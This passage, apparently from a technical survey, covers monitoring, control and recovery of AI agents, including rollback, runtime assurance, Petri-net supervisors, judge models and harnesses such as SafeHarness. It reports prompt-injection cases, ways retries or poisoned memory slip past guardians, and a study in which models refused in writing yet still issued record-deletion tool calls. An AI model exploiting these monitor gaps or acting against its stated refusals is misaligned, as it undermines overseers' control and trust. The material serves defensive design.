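The ring recovers without anyone detecting a fault or keeping a copy of the correct state. But the guarantee covers only scrambled numbers and assumes every machine still follows its rules. Some of an agent's rules are in the same files as the rest of its state, so whoever edits SOUL.md can also change how the agent corrects itself. *Safe Register Token Transfer in a Ring* (2011) points out that the construction also needs atomic communication, in which each read or write behaves as a single, uninterrupted step.

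Few systems need to recover from every state. *Closure and convergence* (Arora and Gouda, 1993) defines fault tolerance for a chosen class of faults. Those faults may push the system out of its legal states, but only into some larger set of states, and the system returns to a legal state once the faults stop. Self-stabilization is the extreme case, in which the larger set contains every state. A guardian's designer could require less, such as recovery from any change to the agent's notes as long as its instructions are intact.

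A guardian can provide convergence from outside by overwriting the agent's files with a good copy, but this doesn't provide closure. If the shop's agent tends to write false notes, it will leave the legitimate set after every reset, and more frequent resets only reduce the time it spends outside it.

### Reconciliation

Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs software across many machines, works from a written description of the correct state. Its documentation page, Kubernetes' *Controllers*, compares the method to a thermostat, which switches the heating on or off to bring a room closer to a set temperature. If the shop ran its agent on Kubernetes, the steps would be:

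1. The shop declares a desired state, such as three running copies of the agent.
2. A controller, which is a program that runs in a loop, observes how many copies are running.
3. If there are two, it starts another. If there are four, it stops one.
4. It goes back to step 2.

Whoever can edit the declaration decides what is correct. The controller replaces a missing copy regardless of why it is missing, so it can handle causes that nobody foresaw. It also replaces a copy that an employee stopped on purpose without editing the declaration.

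Kubernetes is designed so that a busy cluster of machines need never reach a stable state, as long as its controllers can keep making useful changes. Dijkstra's convergence is a stronger guarantee, but it applies only once faults stop. Kubernetes is also designed around many simple controllers rather than one large one, and each controller uses labels to identify its own resources so that it does not delete another's.

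*Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), a system for training agents, adapts reconciliation by reacting to status updates as they arrive and periodically listing all its jobs in case it missed an update. It trusts its own central record over what it observes from the cluster, because network failures can delay those observations. Late reports can also cause a guardian to reset an agent that has already recovered.

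*Context Kubernetes* (2026) manages the company knowledge that agents read, and its correction depends on how the system differs from the correct state. It retries a disconnected source and marks whatever depends on it as stale, restarts an unhealthy component, and can alert, throttle or suspend when it finds an anomaly. An out-of-date document therefore doesn't trigger a full reset.

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) separates what the user intends, what policy authorises, what the system observes and what results. The shop's 60 mistaken refunds might be fully authorised even though nobody intended them. If the observed state differs from the authorised state, the system can cancel, isolate or escalate, but a result that fails the success criteria may lead only to a retry. If the user's intention changes, the system records a new version and leaves the old one intact.

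Declaring the correct state in advance works better for some layers of an agent than for others. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) proposes declaring an agent's tools, memory configuration, safety constraints, and input and output formats separately from the program that runs it. People can then compare and audit versions. But a memory configuration only describes how the agent stores its notes, and nobody can declare in advance what the agent will learn.

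### Agents that are supposed to change

An agent that learns necessarily differs from its earlier baseline. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that update their own memories, tools, skills or workflows from experience. Such agents can build up abilities across tasks, but each update also makes their future behaviour depend on a past event.

A change can be harmless when the agent makes it and become unsafe through reuse. The shop's agent might correctly note that one customer need not send back a broken kettle. If it later summarises its notes as "customers need not return broken goods", it has turned a fact about one case into a policy. Chen and colleagues make a related distinction between permission to store information and "activation authority", which is permission for that information to influence a decision. They add that a successful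 update is evidence that the information is useful, but does not authorise wider use. A guardian that checks only whether the agent was allowed to write to its notes would not detect that a note about one customer had become a policy for all of them.

### The Self-Healing Harness

One way to permit learning is to let the agent propose changes and give another program the power to keep them. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, built a system that does this for rules the agent writes for itself. The agent cannot edit the evaluator, the test cases or the record of accepted rules. The system goes through these steps:

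1. After each turn, inexpensive checks score task completion and coherence from 0 to 1. They trigger if ten scores pass without a gain of at least 0.02 over the best so far while that best is below 0.5, or if a score falls more than 0.15 below the best. An agent that starts a long task with low scores but keeps improving does not trigger them.
2. After a trigger, a costlier tier of checks examines whether the agent called the right tools with the right inputs. If it confirms a failure, the harness saves the session as a test case. A further tier, which can assess the quality of the agent's plan, is off by default.
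3. The agent reads the notice and writes a rule, such as one to check a file's location before deleting anything.
4. The rule takes effect provisionally, because nobody can measure the effect of a rule that is not in force.
5. The harness replays up to three failed sessions and up to two protected cases, which contain things the agent used to do well. It keeps the rule if the target score rises by at least 0.05 in one of the failed sessions and no score in any replayed case falls by 0.05 or more.

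In 16 runs with four models, the agents proposed 2,306 rules and the harness rejected 1,062 of them, including 383 on the basis of replays. Of those 383 rules, 211 (55%) had helped with the failure that prompted them but made something else worse. Those 211 were about a quarter of all the rules that replay accepted or rejected. A guardian that tested only the original failure would have kept them all.

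The true rate of such damage could be higher, since two protected cases are a small sample of what an agent does. But some of the 211 may have been sound rules that the harness rejected by chance, since agents vary from run to run and a fall of 0.05 is small.

When the harness can't replay a session, it uses a weaker test, which counts how often the failure recurs in the next three sessions and has no protected cases. If the harness has no earlier record, it assumes the failure used to occur every time, so a single clean session out of three is enough to make the rule permanent. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for which the harness could not use replay, it rejected no rules.

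The agents' average task-completion scores were higher with the harness than without it in all 16 comparisons, but the difference was statistically significant in only two. In the largest of these, the score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. Tayebati and colleagues did not run a version that adopts every proposed rule immediately, so we can't tell whether the gain came from testing the rules or from the rules themselves.

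Rules that pass individually may also do harm together, so approving each change separately does not ensure that the accumulated baseline is correct. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked through AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, its advantage over the unmodified agent fell from 0.017 in the first quarter of the tasks to −0.016 in the last, while the average number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. The harness retests the whole set of rules, but only on stored cases and only for drops of at least 0.05, so it was unlikely to detect a small decline spread over many tasks.

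### Evidence-Governed Adoption

The harness bases its decision on at most five replayed sessions. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, works out what a statistical guarantee would require. The agent's proposed update is first frozen, so that neither the agent nor anyone else can adjust it to the test. The guardian then draws fresh test data and accepts the update for a limited trial only if it meets these conditions:

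- It improves at least one chosen objective by a set margin, compared with the current version.
- It does not reduce any protected ability by more than a set tolerance, compared with a fixed reference version.
- It passes every mandatory check, such as limits on tool permissions.

The fixed reference prevents slow decline. If each update could score one point lower than the previous one, 20 updates could lower the score by 20 points. If each update must instead score within one point of a fixed version, the total loss can never exceed one point.

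An evaluator, which is often another language model, may also overrate an update, for instance because the update changed the agent's writing style. To estimate this bias, Lonkar scores a separate sample with both the evaluator and a more trusted procedure, such as a panel of people. The rule then uses a cautious estimate of the improvement:

cautious estimate = measured improvement − margin for sampling error − upper estimate of the evaluator's bias.

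In a simulation, Lonkar compared this rule with a naive one that allows for sampling error but not bias. Each condition had 3,000 campaigns of ten updates, and each update had an even chance of being harmful. Harmful updates reduced true performance by 0.10, beneficial ones raised it by 0.25, and an update needed an improvement of at least 0.05 to pass.

| Evaluator's bias | Average measured effect of a harmful update | Campaigns that let one through, naive rule | Campaigns that let one through, Lonkar's rule |
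|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | 0 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 |
| 0.10 | 0.00 | 0 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 |
| 0.25 | +0.15 | 2,997 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 |

The result at a bias of 0.25 follows almost directly from the settings, because a harmful update then appears to be an improvement of 0.15, well above the threshold. All ten updates are beneficial by chance in one campaign out of 1,024, or about three in 3,000, so the naive rule probably failed in nearly every campaign that included a harmful update.

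With 5,000 observations in each sample, Lonkar's rule also accepted fewer beneficial updates than the naive rule did, between 53% and 76% compared with 100%. With 20,000, Lonkar's rule accepted all of them.

A simulation can test whether the formula works when its assumptions hold and how much data it needs. It can't measure how biased real evaluators are or how often real agents propose harmful updates, because the experimenter chose those numbers. Lonkar states that the simulation is not evidence about any real agent. In a further test, he set the bias to 0.25 but estimated it from cases where it was only 0.05. His rule then accepted a harmful update in all 3,000 campaigns. A team that measured its evaluator's bias on easy questions could make the same mistake without knowing it.

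Lonkar's conservative formula also requires a lot of data. To reliably detect an effect that exceeds the threshold by 0.10, it requires 84,564 observations per measure for the first update and 231,929 for the hundredth. If each observation took a minute, collecting enough for the first update would take almost 59 days for a single measure. Less conservative methods might require far fewer observations, but the harness replays only five sessions.

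### Outdated and corrupted baselines

If a baseline's owner goes too long without updating it, the guardian treats every legitimate change since the last approval as a deviation and undoes work that it should have kept. In one small case, soul-guardian removed unapproved notes about tools. In the AWS outage of October 2025, an automated process replaced a newer network plan with an outdated one.

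If the owner updates the baseline after a corruption, the guardian protects the corrupted version, as soul-guardian does when its owner runs `init` on an altered file. Careless approval has the same effect. In openclaw-superpowers, accepting a change immediately makes it part of the baseline, and an owner who gets a long list of harmless changes every Sunday may stop reading it.

Faster approval reduces the first danger but increases the second, so no updating schedule avoids both. A guardian can at least check for signs that the baseline is the problem. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025) notes that similar differences tend to recur in long-lived cloud systems, and its reconciliation system reuses what it learned from earlier differences. If the agent rewrites the same note every week after the shop's guardian removes it, the note may be true.

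When the baseline does need replacing, Lonkar proposes comparing the new one with the old one in what he calls a bridge test, again with fresh data. The permitted losses add up, so if three successive replacements may each lose 0.02 and the current version may fall 0.05 below the latest baseline, the current version can be at most 0.11 worse than the original. This limit is valid only if the measures and the types of task stay the same, which is difficult for a shop that starts selling something new.

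The person or program that approves a change should be separate from the agent that proposed it. An agent with access to its owner's computer might be able to run the approval command itself, so a confirmation on the same machine is weak evidence of independent approval. *Context Kubernetes* calls for an external approval channel with a separate authentication factor. A code on the owner's phone would be one option. A designer can avoid requesting approval for every change by sorting changes by risk before testing them. Lonkar suggests that new wording might be low-risk, a change to memory retrieval medium-risk, and access to sensitive data or payments high-risk.

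Provenance is a record of where each piece of state came from and who approved it. It can't establish that the information is true, but it makes later repair more precise. If the shop discovers that a web page contained false information, it can remove the notes that came from that page and keep the others. The record has to follow information through summaries, because a note that the agent wrote after reading a hostile page would otherwise look like the agent's own observation.

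Keeping several old versions helps only if at least one predates the corruption. Suppose the shop saves a copy every day, keeps seven, and discovers a false rule ten days after it was added. All seven copies contain it. Also keeping one copy from each of the past 12 weeks would take little space and provide a clean one. The shop should also check that the copies exist. In a Linux Foundation Forum thread, *Revision History*, a Kubernetes user had set the limit on old versions to ten but could find only two. If a clean copy exists, the shop can restore it and then reapply the legitimate changes made since, provided its records identify them.

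## How does a guardian detect that an agent has deviated?

Comparing files with a baseline reveals changes in what an agent has stored, but many deviations appear only in what the agent does. To catch those, a guardian needs signals from the running agent. The simplest signal is that the agent has gone silent, which takes almost no computation to detect but reveals very little. The signal that takes the most computation is a second model's evaluation of the agent's work as it runs.

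### Timeouts

A guardian that monitors a heartbeat needs a rule for how long a silence counts as failure. In an asynchronous system, which has no upper limit on how long a message or a computation may take, no silence is long enough to prove that the agent has failed. If the guardian has received nothing for ten minutes, the agent may have crashed, or its next message may arrive in the eleventh minute. The guardian has received the same messages in both cases, so no program can tell them apart.

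In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), Chandra and Toueg accepted that detectors make mistakes and classified detectors by two properties. Completeness means that the detector eventually suspects components that have crashed, and accuracy limits how often it suspects working ones. A useful detector needs both, since it could be complete by suspecting everything or accurate by suspecting nothing. They proved that computers can still reach consensus (agree on a single value) with detectors that make infinitely many mistakes. Some of these detectors allow consensus however many computers crash, while others require a majority to stay up.

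That proof gives little reassurance about a guardian that resets agents on suspicion. In a consensus algorithm, a wrongly suspected computer keeps its data and carries on when its message arrives, but an agent that is wrongly reset loses work.

Suppose a coding agent makes 2,000 tool calls a day, and one healthy call in 1,000 takes more than five minutes. With a five-minute timeout, the guardian will wrongly flag two healthy calls a day as hung. If only one healthy call in 100,000 takes more than an hour, a one-hour timeout reduces these false suspicions to one every 50 days, but a call that has hung will block the agent for an hour. Separate timeouts for each tool help, since reading a file should take seconds and running a large test suite may take an hour. The guardian can also lengthen a timeout after each false suspicion, which eventually ends the false suspicions if delays have an upper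 bound, even an unknown one.

### Rules on each action

Because the harness runs the tool calls, a guardian can check each one against a list of rules before it takes effect. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentSpec, a framework that works this way, with rules against unauthorised access to sensitive records, for example. Such checks are fast, and anyone can see which rule blocked an action. But people have to write the rules for each new setting, and a rule about single actions can't catch a danger that builds up over several, as with the shop agent's mistaken refunds.

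Wang and colleagues give the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The robot starts boiling water, and its owner then asks it to fetch a package from the porch. Neither turning on the stove nor going to the porch breaks the rule by itself. A guardian that waits for a violation reacts only after the robot has been away for ten minutes, when the pot may already have boiled dry.

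The rules also need to apply to what the agent does, regardless of what it writes about its intentions. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) asked seven models to delete a patient's record "just for fun". Six refused in writing, but four of those six still made tool calls, and some tried to run code that would have removed the record. This shows that an agent's actions can differ from what it writes. However, each model did the task only once under these conditions, and the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in current agents.

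### Loops and stalled progress

A guardian that records recent actions can detect an agent that is active but making no progress. Yu and colleagues flagged any run with three or more identical tool calls in a row. In one flagged run, the agent had to calculate an average profit from a file. It got the right answer early, then repeated the calculation until it reached the ten-turn limit.

This check takes almost no compute, but an agent can easily evade it by accident. An agent that alternates between two useless calls, or adds a space to its command each time, never makes three identical calls in a row. The check can also flag healthy behaviour, since an agent waiting for a deployment to finish may have good reason to request its status 50 times. A designer could exempt status requests from the count and give them a time limit instead. To detect an agent that keeps trying different things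 without success, the guardian needs some measure of progress, such as the task scores the Self-Healing Harness tracks.

Yu and colleagues also propose a supervisory layer that terminates the run if the agent's actions don't match its stated intentions or if it gets stuck in a loop. They tested the check for mismatched actions by replaying recorded failures, and it flagged every unsafe call before the call ran, but a replay can't show what a live agent would have done after being blocked.

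### Predicting unsafe states

Wang and colleagues built ProbGuard to intervene before a rule is broken. It estimates how likely the agent is to stay safe from its current situation onwards, in these steps:

1. A developer writes a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for ten minutes. Each combination of answers is an abstract state. Three questions give at most eight, and the developer removes the impossible ones and marks the unsafe ones.
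2. The developer runs the agent many times, and ProbGuard counts how often each abstract state follows each other one. In Wang and colleagues' example, a robot in the kitchen with the stove off turned it on in 31 of 184 recorded steps, or 16.85%.
3. These frequencies define a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current state. ProbGuard can add one to the count of every permitted step, so that a step it has never seen does not get a probability of zero. If a state has 184 recorded departures and three permitted successors, an unseen successor gets 1/187, or about 0.5%.
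4. While the agent works, ProbGuard identifies its current abstract state and uses the chain to calculate the probability that it will never reach an unsafe one.
5. If that probability is below a chosen threshold, ProbGuard intervenes.

An invented example shows how the fourth step works. Suppose that a robot in the kitchen with the stove on finishes cooking and turns it off with probability 0.8, and otherwise leaves the room. Once outside, it returns in time with probability 0.6 and stays away too long with probability 0.4. Let *p* be its probability of staying safe from the kitchen and *q* the same probability from outside. Then

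*p* = 0.8 + 0.2*q* and *q* = 0.6*p*,

which gives *p* = 0.91 and *q* = 0.55. With a threshold of 0.9, the guardian intervenes as soon as the robot leaves the kitchen. With a threshold of 0.95, it intervenes whenever the stove is on, so the robot can hardly cook. With a threshold of 0.5, it does nothing until the ten minutes are up.

ProbGuard can respond by halting the agent or by re-prompting it, which means adding a warning to its instructions. In one illustration, the probability of staying safe is 0.86, below the threshold of 0.9. The warning includes the rule at risk, the current state and the step that makes a violation likely, and the agent then decides what to do.

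Wang and colleagues tested both responses on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o mini, an older and fairly weak model:

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Re-prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

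Halting at the strictest threshold cut unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the agent completed less than a fifth as many tasks as it did unmonitored. Re-prompting at the same threshold cut unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the original completions.

The first row adds up to 100%, apart from rounding, which suggests that every unmonitored run ended either unsafely or with a completed task. If so, halting at 0.9 prevented about 38 unsafe runs per 100 tasks and lost 49 completions, so more than half of the runs it stopped would probably have ended well. Re-prompting prevented about 27 unsafe runs and lost 12 completions. It lost fewer completions for each unsafe run prevented because an agent can still finish after a mistaken warning. But it depends on the agent heeding the warning, so it is a poor choice against an agent following an intruder's instructions.

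ProbGuard's other test was in a driving simulator, with driving software that uses no language model. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives and warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead. In three of the seven scenarios, however, the average warning at that threshold came less than a second before the violation. Raising the threshold to 0.7 extended the longest warning to 38.66 seconds, but ProbGuard then raised a false alarm on every safe drive.

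ProbGuard needs little computation while the agent runs, because it can calculate the probabilities in advance and look them up in less than 50 milliseconds for a model with 32 states. Most of the work is in preparation. Wang and colleagues used 30 recorded runs per household task, but certifying the estimate to within 0.1 with 95% confidence would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs. An error of 0.1 is larger than the gap between 0.86 and the threshold of 0.9.

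More data would not fix a badly chosen set of questions. If none of them covers whether the agent has read a hostile web page, agents that have and have not read one are in the same abstract state and get the same probability. The chain also describes the agent as it was during the recorded runs, and ProbGuard does not update it during use, so its estimates may become unreliable for an agent that learns.

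### Switching while recovery is still possible

Once a guardian can predict danger, it has to determine how late it can intervene. Control engineers have a standard design for this, the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. A complex controller that nobody can fully verify normally runs the system. A second controller is simple enough to verify, and a switch gives it control before the first one takes the system beyond the point where the second can keep it safe. The complex controller can be unpredictable, provided that the switch acts in time. Aerospace engineers call the general approach runtime assurance.

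Suppose a car is heading at *v* metres per second straight for a wall *d* metres away. The trusted controller can only brake, which reduces the speed by *b* metres per second every second. The car needs *v*²/(2*b*) metres to stop, so it is in the safe region as long as *d* is at least that large.

Suppose the switch checks the car every *T* seconds, and the untrusted controller can accelerate by up to *A* metres per second every second. By the next check, the car may have travelled *vT* + ½*AT*² metres and reached a speed of *v* + *AT*. The switch can leave the untrusted controller in charge for another period only if

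*d* ≥ *vT* + ½*AT*² + (*v* + *AT*)²/(2*b*).

If *v* = 10, *b* = 5, *A* = 2 and *T* = 0.5, the car may cover 5.25 metres before the next check and then need 12.1 metres to stop, so the switch has to brake once the wall is less than 17.35 metres away. Other rules for the switch give different results at the same speed:

| What the switch checks | Brakes when the wall is closer than | Result |
|---|---|---|
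| Whether the car could hit the wall before the next check | 5.25 m | Hits it at 6.9 m/s or more |
| Whether the car could stop if it braked now | 10 m | Hits it, because stopping takes 10 m |
| Whether it could still stop after the proposed action, here keeping a steady speed | 15 m | Stops in time |
| Whether it could still stop after the worst possible action | 17.35 m | Stops in time |

The third rule restricts the untrusted controller less than the fourth because the switch can check the proposed action instead of allowing for the worst possible one. A harness can do the same when an agent submits a tool call. Cautious assumptions can also cause unnecessary interventions. If a designer halves *b* to allow for a wet road, braking has to start at 29.45 metres, which is 12 metres earlier than a dry road requires.

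It is often unclear what the simple trusted controller should be for an AI agent. Removing a coding agent's write permission usually stops it safely, but not halfway through moving a database to another server, when stopping may leave neither copy usable. Before such a move starts, the guardian would have to check that something trustworthy can finish or reverse it.

Where no stopping formula exists, a guardian can try to learn one. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues used simulators to train a guardrail called ReGuard on the eventual consequences of actions. ReGuard is a small language model that reads a text description of the situation and estimates the closest the system will come to failure if it takes the agent's proposed action and then does its best to avoid failing. For the car, this quantity is *d* − *v*²/(2*b*), and a negative value means that a crash is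 unavoidable. If the estimate is not positive, ReGuard substitutes a recovery action.

In the driving simulator, Pandya and colleagues also tested a monitor trained only to detect whether the next action would cause an immediate crash. Adding a recovery policy barely improved the success rate because the monitor, like the first rule in the table, tended to trigger too late for any recovery. When ReGuard itself drove, it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 85.2% for a version given exact positions instead of text. But ReGuard was overconfident about its own recovery policy, detecting only 56% of the cases in which the policy was going to fail.

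This kind of training requires a simulator that models consequences reliably. Driving and shopping carts can be simulated, but no comparable simulator exists for an agent that answers a company's email.

### Supervising tool calls with a Petri net

Tool calls change a system in separate steps, so a guardian can sometimes work out the safe region by listing the possible states. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) proposed a supervisor that does this with a Petri net, a diagram in which actions use up and produce marks. When a person approves a software release, the net gains an approval mark, and deploying the release uses it up, so the number of deployments can never exceed the number of approvals. If the approval were stored as an ordinary setting instead, the agent could rely on it twice.

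The harness executes a proposed tool call only if it passes four checks:

- The proposal corresponds to an action in the net.
- A separate validator accepts the details, such as the recipient of a message.
- The marks that the action needs are present.
- The supervisor permits the action in the current state.

The fourth check is the counterpart of the switch in the braking example. The harness can't control some events, such as tool results, human decisions and incidents. The supervisor's designer starts from the forbidden states and also rules out every state from which such an event could lead to one of them. A program repeats this step until it finds no more states to rule out, then does the same for states from which the agent could never finish its task.

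Gu and Zhu apply the method to an agent that releases software. An incident may freeze all releases after a rollout has started, and the rollout may then go live during the freeze. They find that safe deployment requires a step that the supervisor can still refuse after the rollout has begun, which a two-phase rollout provides. Without such a step, the agent would be safe only if it never started a rollout.

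Their guarantee is a mathematical proof, and it covers the running system only if the net accurately describes that system. The guarantee fails if the agent can reach the deployment service directly, if the software confuses the production database with the test copy, or if nobody reports an incident to the harness. The net also records which actions occur but doesn't check their content, so if a person approves a patch that contains a hidden back door, the supervisor lets the agent deploy it.

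The theory behind such supervisors comes from factories and similar systems, where disabling an event, such as a motor starting, prevents it from happening. But an agent receives a refusal as an error message and can respond with another proposal. Each proposal requires a call to the model, so a supervisor can keep the agent safe while the agent uses up its whole budget on refused requests.

Gu and Zhu show that the most permissive safe supervisor can make this problem worse. Suppose an agent can finish its task directly or first open a web page that contains a hostile instruction. It tries to open the page with probability *a*. Once it has, each of its proposals is a forbidden deployment with probability *b*, and otherwise it leaves the page and finishes. A permissive supervisor allows the page, because reading it is safe, and refuses only the deployments. A stricter one refuses the page.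 The expected numbers of refusals are

permissive: *ab*/(1 − *b*); strict: *a*/(1 − *a*).

If *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.9, the permissive supervisor refuses 4.5 proposals on average and the strict supervisor refuses 1. If *b* = 0.99, the permissive supervisor's average rises to 49.5. An agent limited to 20 model calls would then run out before finishing in about 41% of runs under the permissive supervisor, compared with about one in a million under the strict one.

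These formulas assume that a refused agent chooses again with the same probabilities. A real agent may learn from the error, repeat itself or give up. Safety does not depend on that assumption, because the net returns the same result for the same request while its state is unchanged. Retries can get past a guardian that makes random errors. If a judge wrongly approves a forbidden action 2% of the time, and its errors are independent, an agent that asks 50 times has a 64% chance of getting approval at least once.

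### A second model as judge

A second language model can read the agent's plan, tool calls and results and check whether they still serve the user's request. It can detect problems that no rule covers, such as a refund that is within the limit but based on a misread email. But it adds delay and expense, can be wrong about ordinary cases, and may be misled by the same hostile text as the agent.

Pandya and colleagues found that general-purpose models judged safety poorly in their driving simulator. They asked each model whether any action could still keep the car safe, and scored the answers on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms. GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning, scored 0.29. The best of the five general-purpose models scored 0.78, and ReGuard scored 0.99. Estimating collisions from written distances and angles is an unusual task, and newer models with more time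 to reason might do much better. On the shopping task, where the agent had to keep a cart under $50, GPT-4o and ReGuard each succeeded from seven of eight starting carts.

A guardian can call a judge only when checks that use less compute have found something suspicious. *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge this way in a system that repairs failed runs. After a failure, the system analyses the record of the run, and a model writes guidance on what went wrong. The agent then tries again with the guidance at the start of its instructions.

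Guidance on its own wears off. In 173 repeated runs, 99% of agents were following it immediately afterwards, 71% still were after five tool calls, and fewer than half were after 13. AgentTether therefore also monitors the new attempt, using four checks:

- Loop detection looks for repeated calls to the same tool with identical inputs.
- The intent check converts the goal and the current action into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measures how far apart they are. The limit is 0.35 for destructive actions and 0.55 for gathering information, so a deletion has to match the goal more closely than a search does. A second model confirms high-risk cases.
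- The expectation check compares the agent's actions with the corrections that the guidance called for, and warns of unexpected destructive actions.
- The structural check reminds the agent of corrections it still has not made, either after at least five steps or before it submits its work. It does so at most three times per run.

After a positive result, AgentTether intervenes only if it has explicit evidence and guidance that is still in force. It pauses between interventions and chooses the least disruptive correction, usually a note added to a tool's result. It stops intervening once the agent has made all the expected corrections.

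Zhao and colleagues tested the system on 123 customer-service tasks that an agent based on the model Qwen3.7-max had failed. With up to three further attempts, simple retries repaired 43% of them, guidance alone repaired 60%, and guidance with monitoring repaired 69%. Adding monitoring to guidance increased the average time per task from 13.5 to 15.6 minutes and slightly increased the amount of text the models processed.

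The benchmark had already identified which runs failed, so these figures do not measure how well AgentTether would distinguish failed runs from successful ones or how often it would disrupt an agent that was working correctly. The 83 banking tasks provide some evidence about such disruption. Monitoring repaired 13 tasks that guidance alone did not, but failed to repair three that guidance alone had repaired. AgentTether intervened an average of 11.3 times in each task it helped and 29.3 times in each task it harmed. In the harmed tasks, many of the warnings concerned actions that change records. When warnings kept recurring around an action the task required, the agent could end up revising its plan instead of taking the action.

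## How is a deviating agent restored, and how does it rejoin the system?

AgentTether usually responds to a deviation by adding a note to a tool's result, which leaves all the agent's work in place. Other guardians restore the agent's memory, replace the agent, or withdraw the model it runs on. Stronger responses generally remove more causes of deviation but also discard more good work.

### Responses in order of how much they discard

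| Response | What it discards | Causes it can remove | Causes it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective message | Nothing | A slip that the agent can recognise | Hostile text or false notes that the agent still reads |
| Fewer permissions | Some of the agent's abilities | None, though it limits the harm | All of them |
| Pause | Time | Temporary outside problems, such as an overloaded server | Anything in the agent's own state |
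| Cleared conversation | The current conversation | Confusion or hostile text that exists only there | False notes and altered files |
| Restored memory and files | Everything stored since the checkpoint | False notes and altered instructions newer than the checkpoint | Older corruption, broken tools |
| Replaced agent | The agent's whole state | Corruption anywhere in that copy | Flaws in the model, hostile text that arrives again |
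| Earlier model version | A training update, for every agent that uses it | Faults that the update introduced | Older faults, and notes that agents wrote after the update |

Suppose the shop's agent reads a supplier's web page with a hidden instruction to refund every complaint in full. A warning may stop the refunds for a while, but the instruction stays in the conversation. Clearing the conversation removes it, but not any copy the agent has saved in its notes. Restoring the notes from a checkpoint made before the visit removes that copy too. Even a new agent will read the same page when it looks up the supplier's prices, so somebody also has to block the page.

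*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six ways to interrupt an agent. A guardian can pause it, escalate to a person, narrow its capabilities, modify the details of an action, defer the action until some condition holds, or roll back an effect that has already happened. Only rollback repairs earlier damage, and it cannot undo some effects, such as a sent email.

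Some designs are meant to keep part of what a reset would lose. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) proposes that a supervisor replace a stuck agent with a new one and give the new agent a summary of what its predecessor tried. The summary stops the new agent from repeating a failed strategy, but it can also pass on a mistake, as compaction can.

A guardian can restore an agent's memory without replacing all of it. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a memory system at LinkedIn that stores information in a hierarchy. When an entry changes, the system refreshes that entry and the levels above it without rebuilding the whole index. A guardian that deletes a false note would also have to refresh any summary that includes it.

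### SafeHarness

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEHARNESS*, combined several of these responses in one harness. It filters incoming text for hostile instructions and then handles the agent's actions as follows:

1. Every three steps, the harness saves a checkpoint. This includes the agent's files, the length of its execution history, and a protected memory store that records where each entry came from.
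2. When the agent proposes a tool call, a set of rules gives the call a risk score from 0 to 1. Normally, the harness allows the call if the score is below 0.3 and blocks it if the score is 0.7 or more.
3. For scores in between, a second model labels the call safe, uncertain or unsafe. If the label is "unsafe", the harness blocks the call and reduces the agent's permissions by one level.
4. If the label is "uncertain", the second model then has to decide whether the call came from the user's intentions or from an injected instruction. If it decides on injection, the harness blocks the call, restores the latest checkpoint and reduces the permissions by one level.
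5. After five safe steps in a row, the agent regains one level.

At level 0 the agent may use every tool. Level 1 removes destructive tools, level 2 also removes network access, level 3 also removes tools that run commands, and level 4 leaves only read-only tools. An agent at level 4 needs 20 safe steps in a row to regain full permissions.

The checkpoint includes the memory store because a false entry could otherwise remain after the rollback and mislead the restored agent. But the harness saves checkpoints on a schedule, without testing whether the state is sound. If a false entry arrives at step 2 and the harness detects the attack at step 5, the checkpoint from step 3 already contains the entry. The harness also rolls back only when the second model was uncertain at first. If that model immediately labels a call unsafe, the harness blocks the call but does not restore the files and memory,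 so any hostile text in them that prompted the call remains.

Lin and colleagues tested SafeHarness on 200 tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, a benchmark in which refusal is the correct response to 63% of tasks. They ran each task without an attack and under five kinds of attack, using simulated tools. These are the averages for agents based on DeepSeek-V3.2 in its non-thinking mode:

| Agent | Protection | Unsafe runs | Successful attacks | Tasks completed | Attacked tasks completed safely |
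|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | None | 51.2% | 49.2% | 95.3% | 45.6% |
| Single agent | Safety policy in the prompt | 40.7% | 38.7% | 94.7% | 55.7% |
| Single agent | SafeHarness | 28.7% | 26.4% | 94.3% | 67.5% |
| Agent with a critic | None | 45.0% | 39.4% | 86.5% | 48.1% |
| Agent with a critic | Safety policy in the prompt | 31.9% | 29.2% | 91.8% | 62.3% |
| Agent with a critic | SafeHarness | 26.3% | 20.2% | 77.9% | 59.4% |
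| Agent that stores skills | None | 62.0% | 60.9% | 95.3% | 33.9% |
| Agent that stores skills | Safety policy in the prompt | 54.2% | 53.0% | 95.3% | 41.9% |
| Agent that stores skills | SafeHarness | 39.2% | 38.0% | 95.1% | 56.5% |

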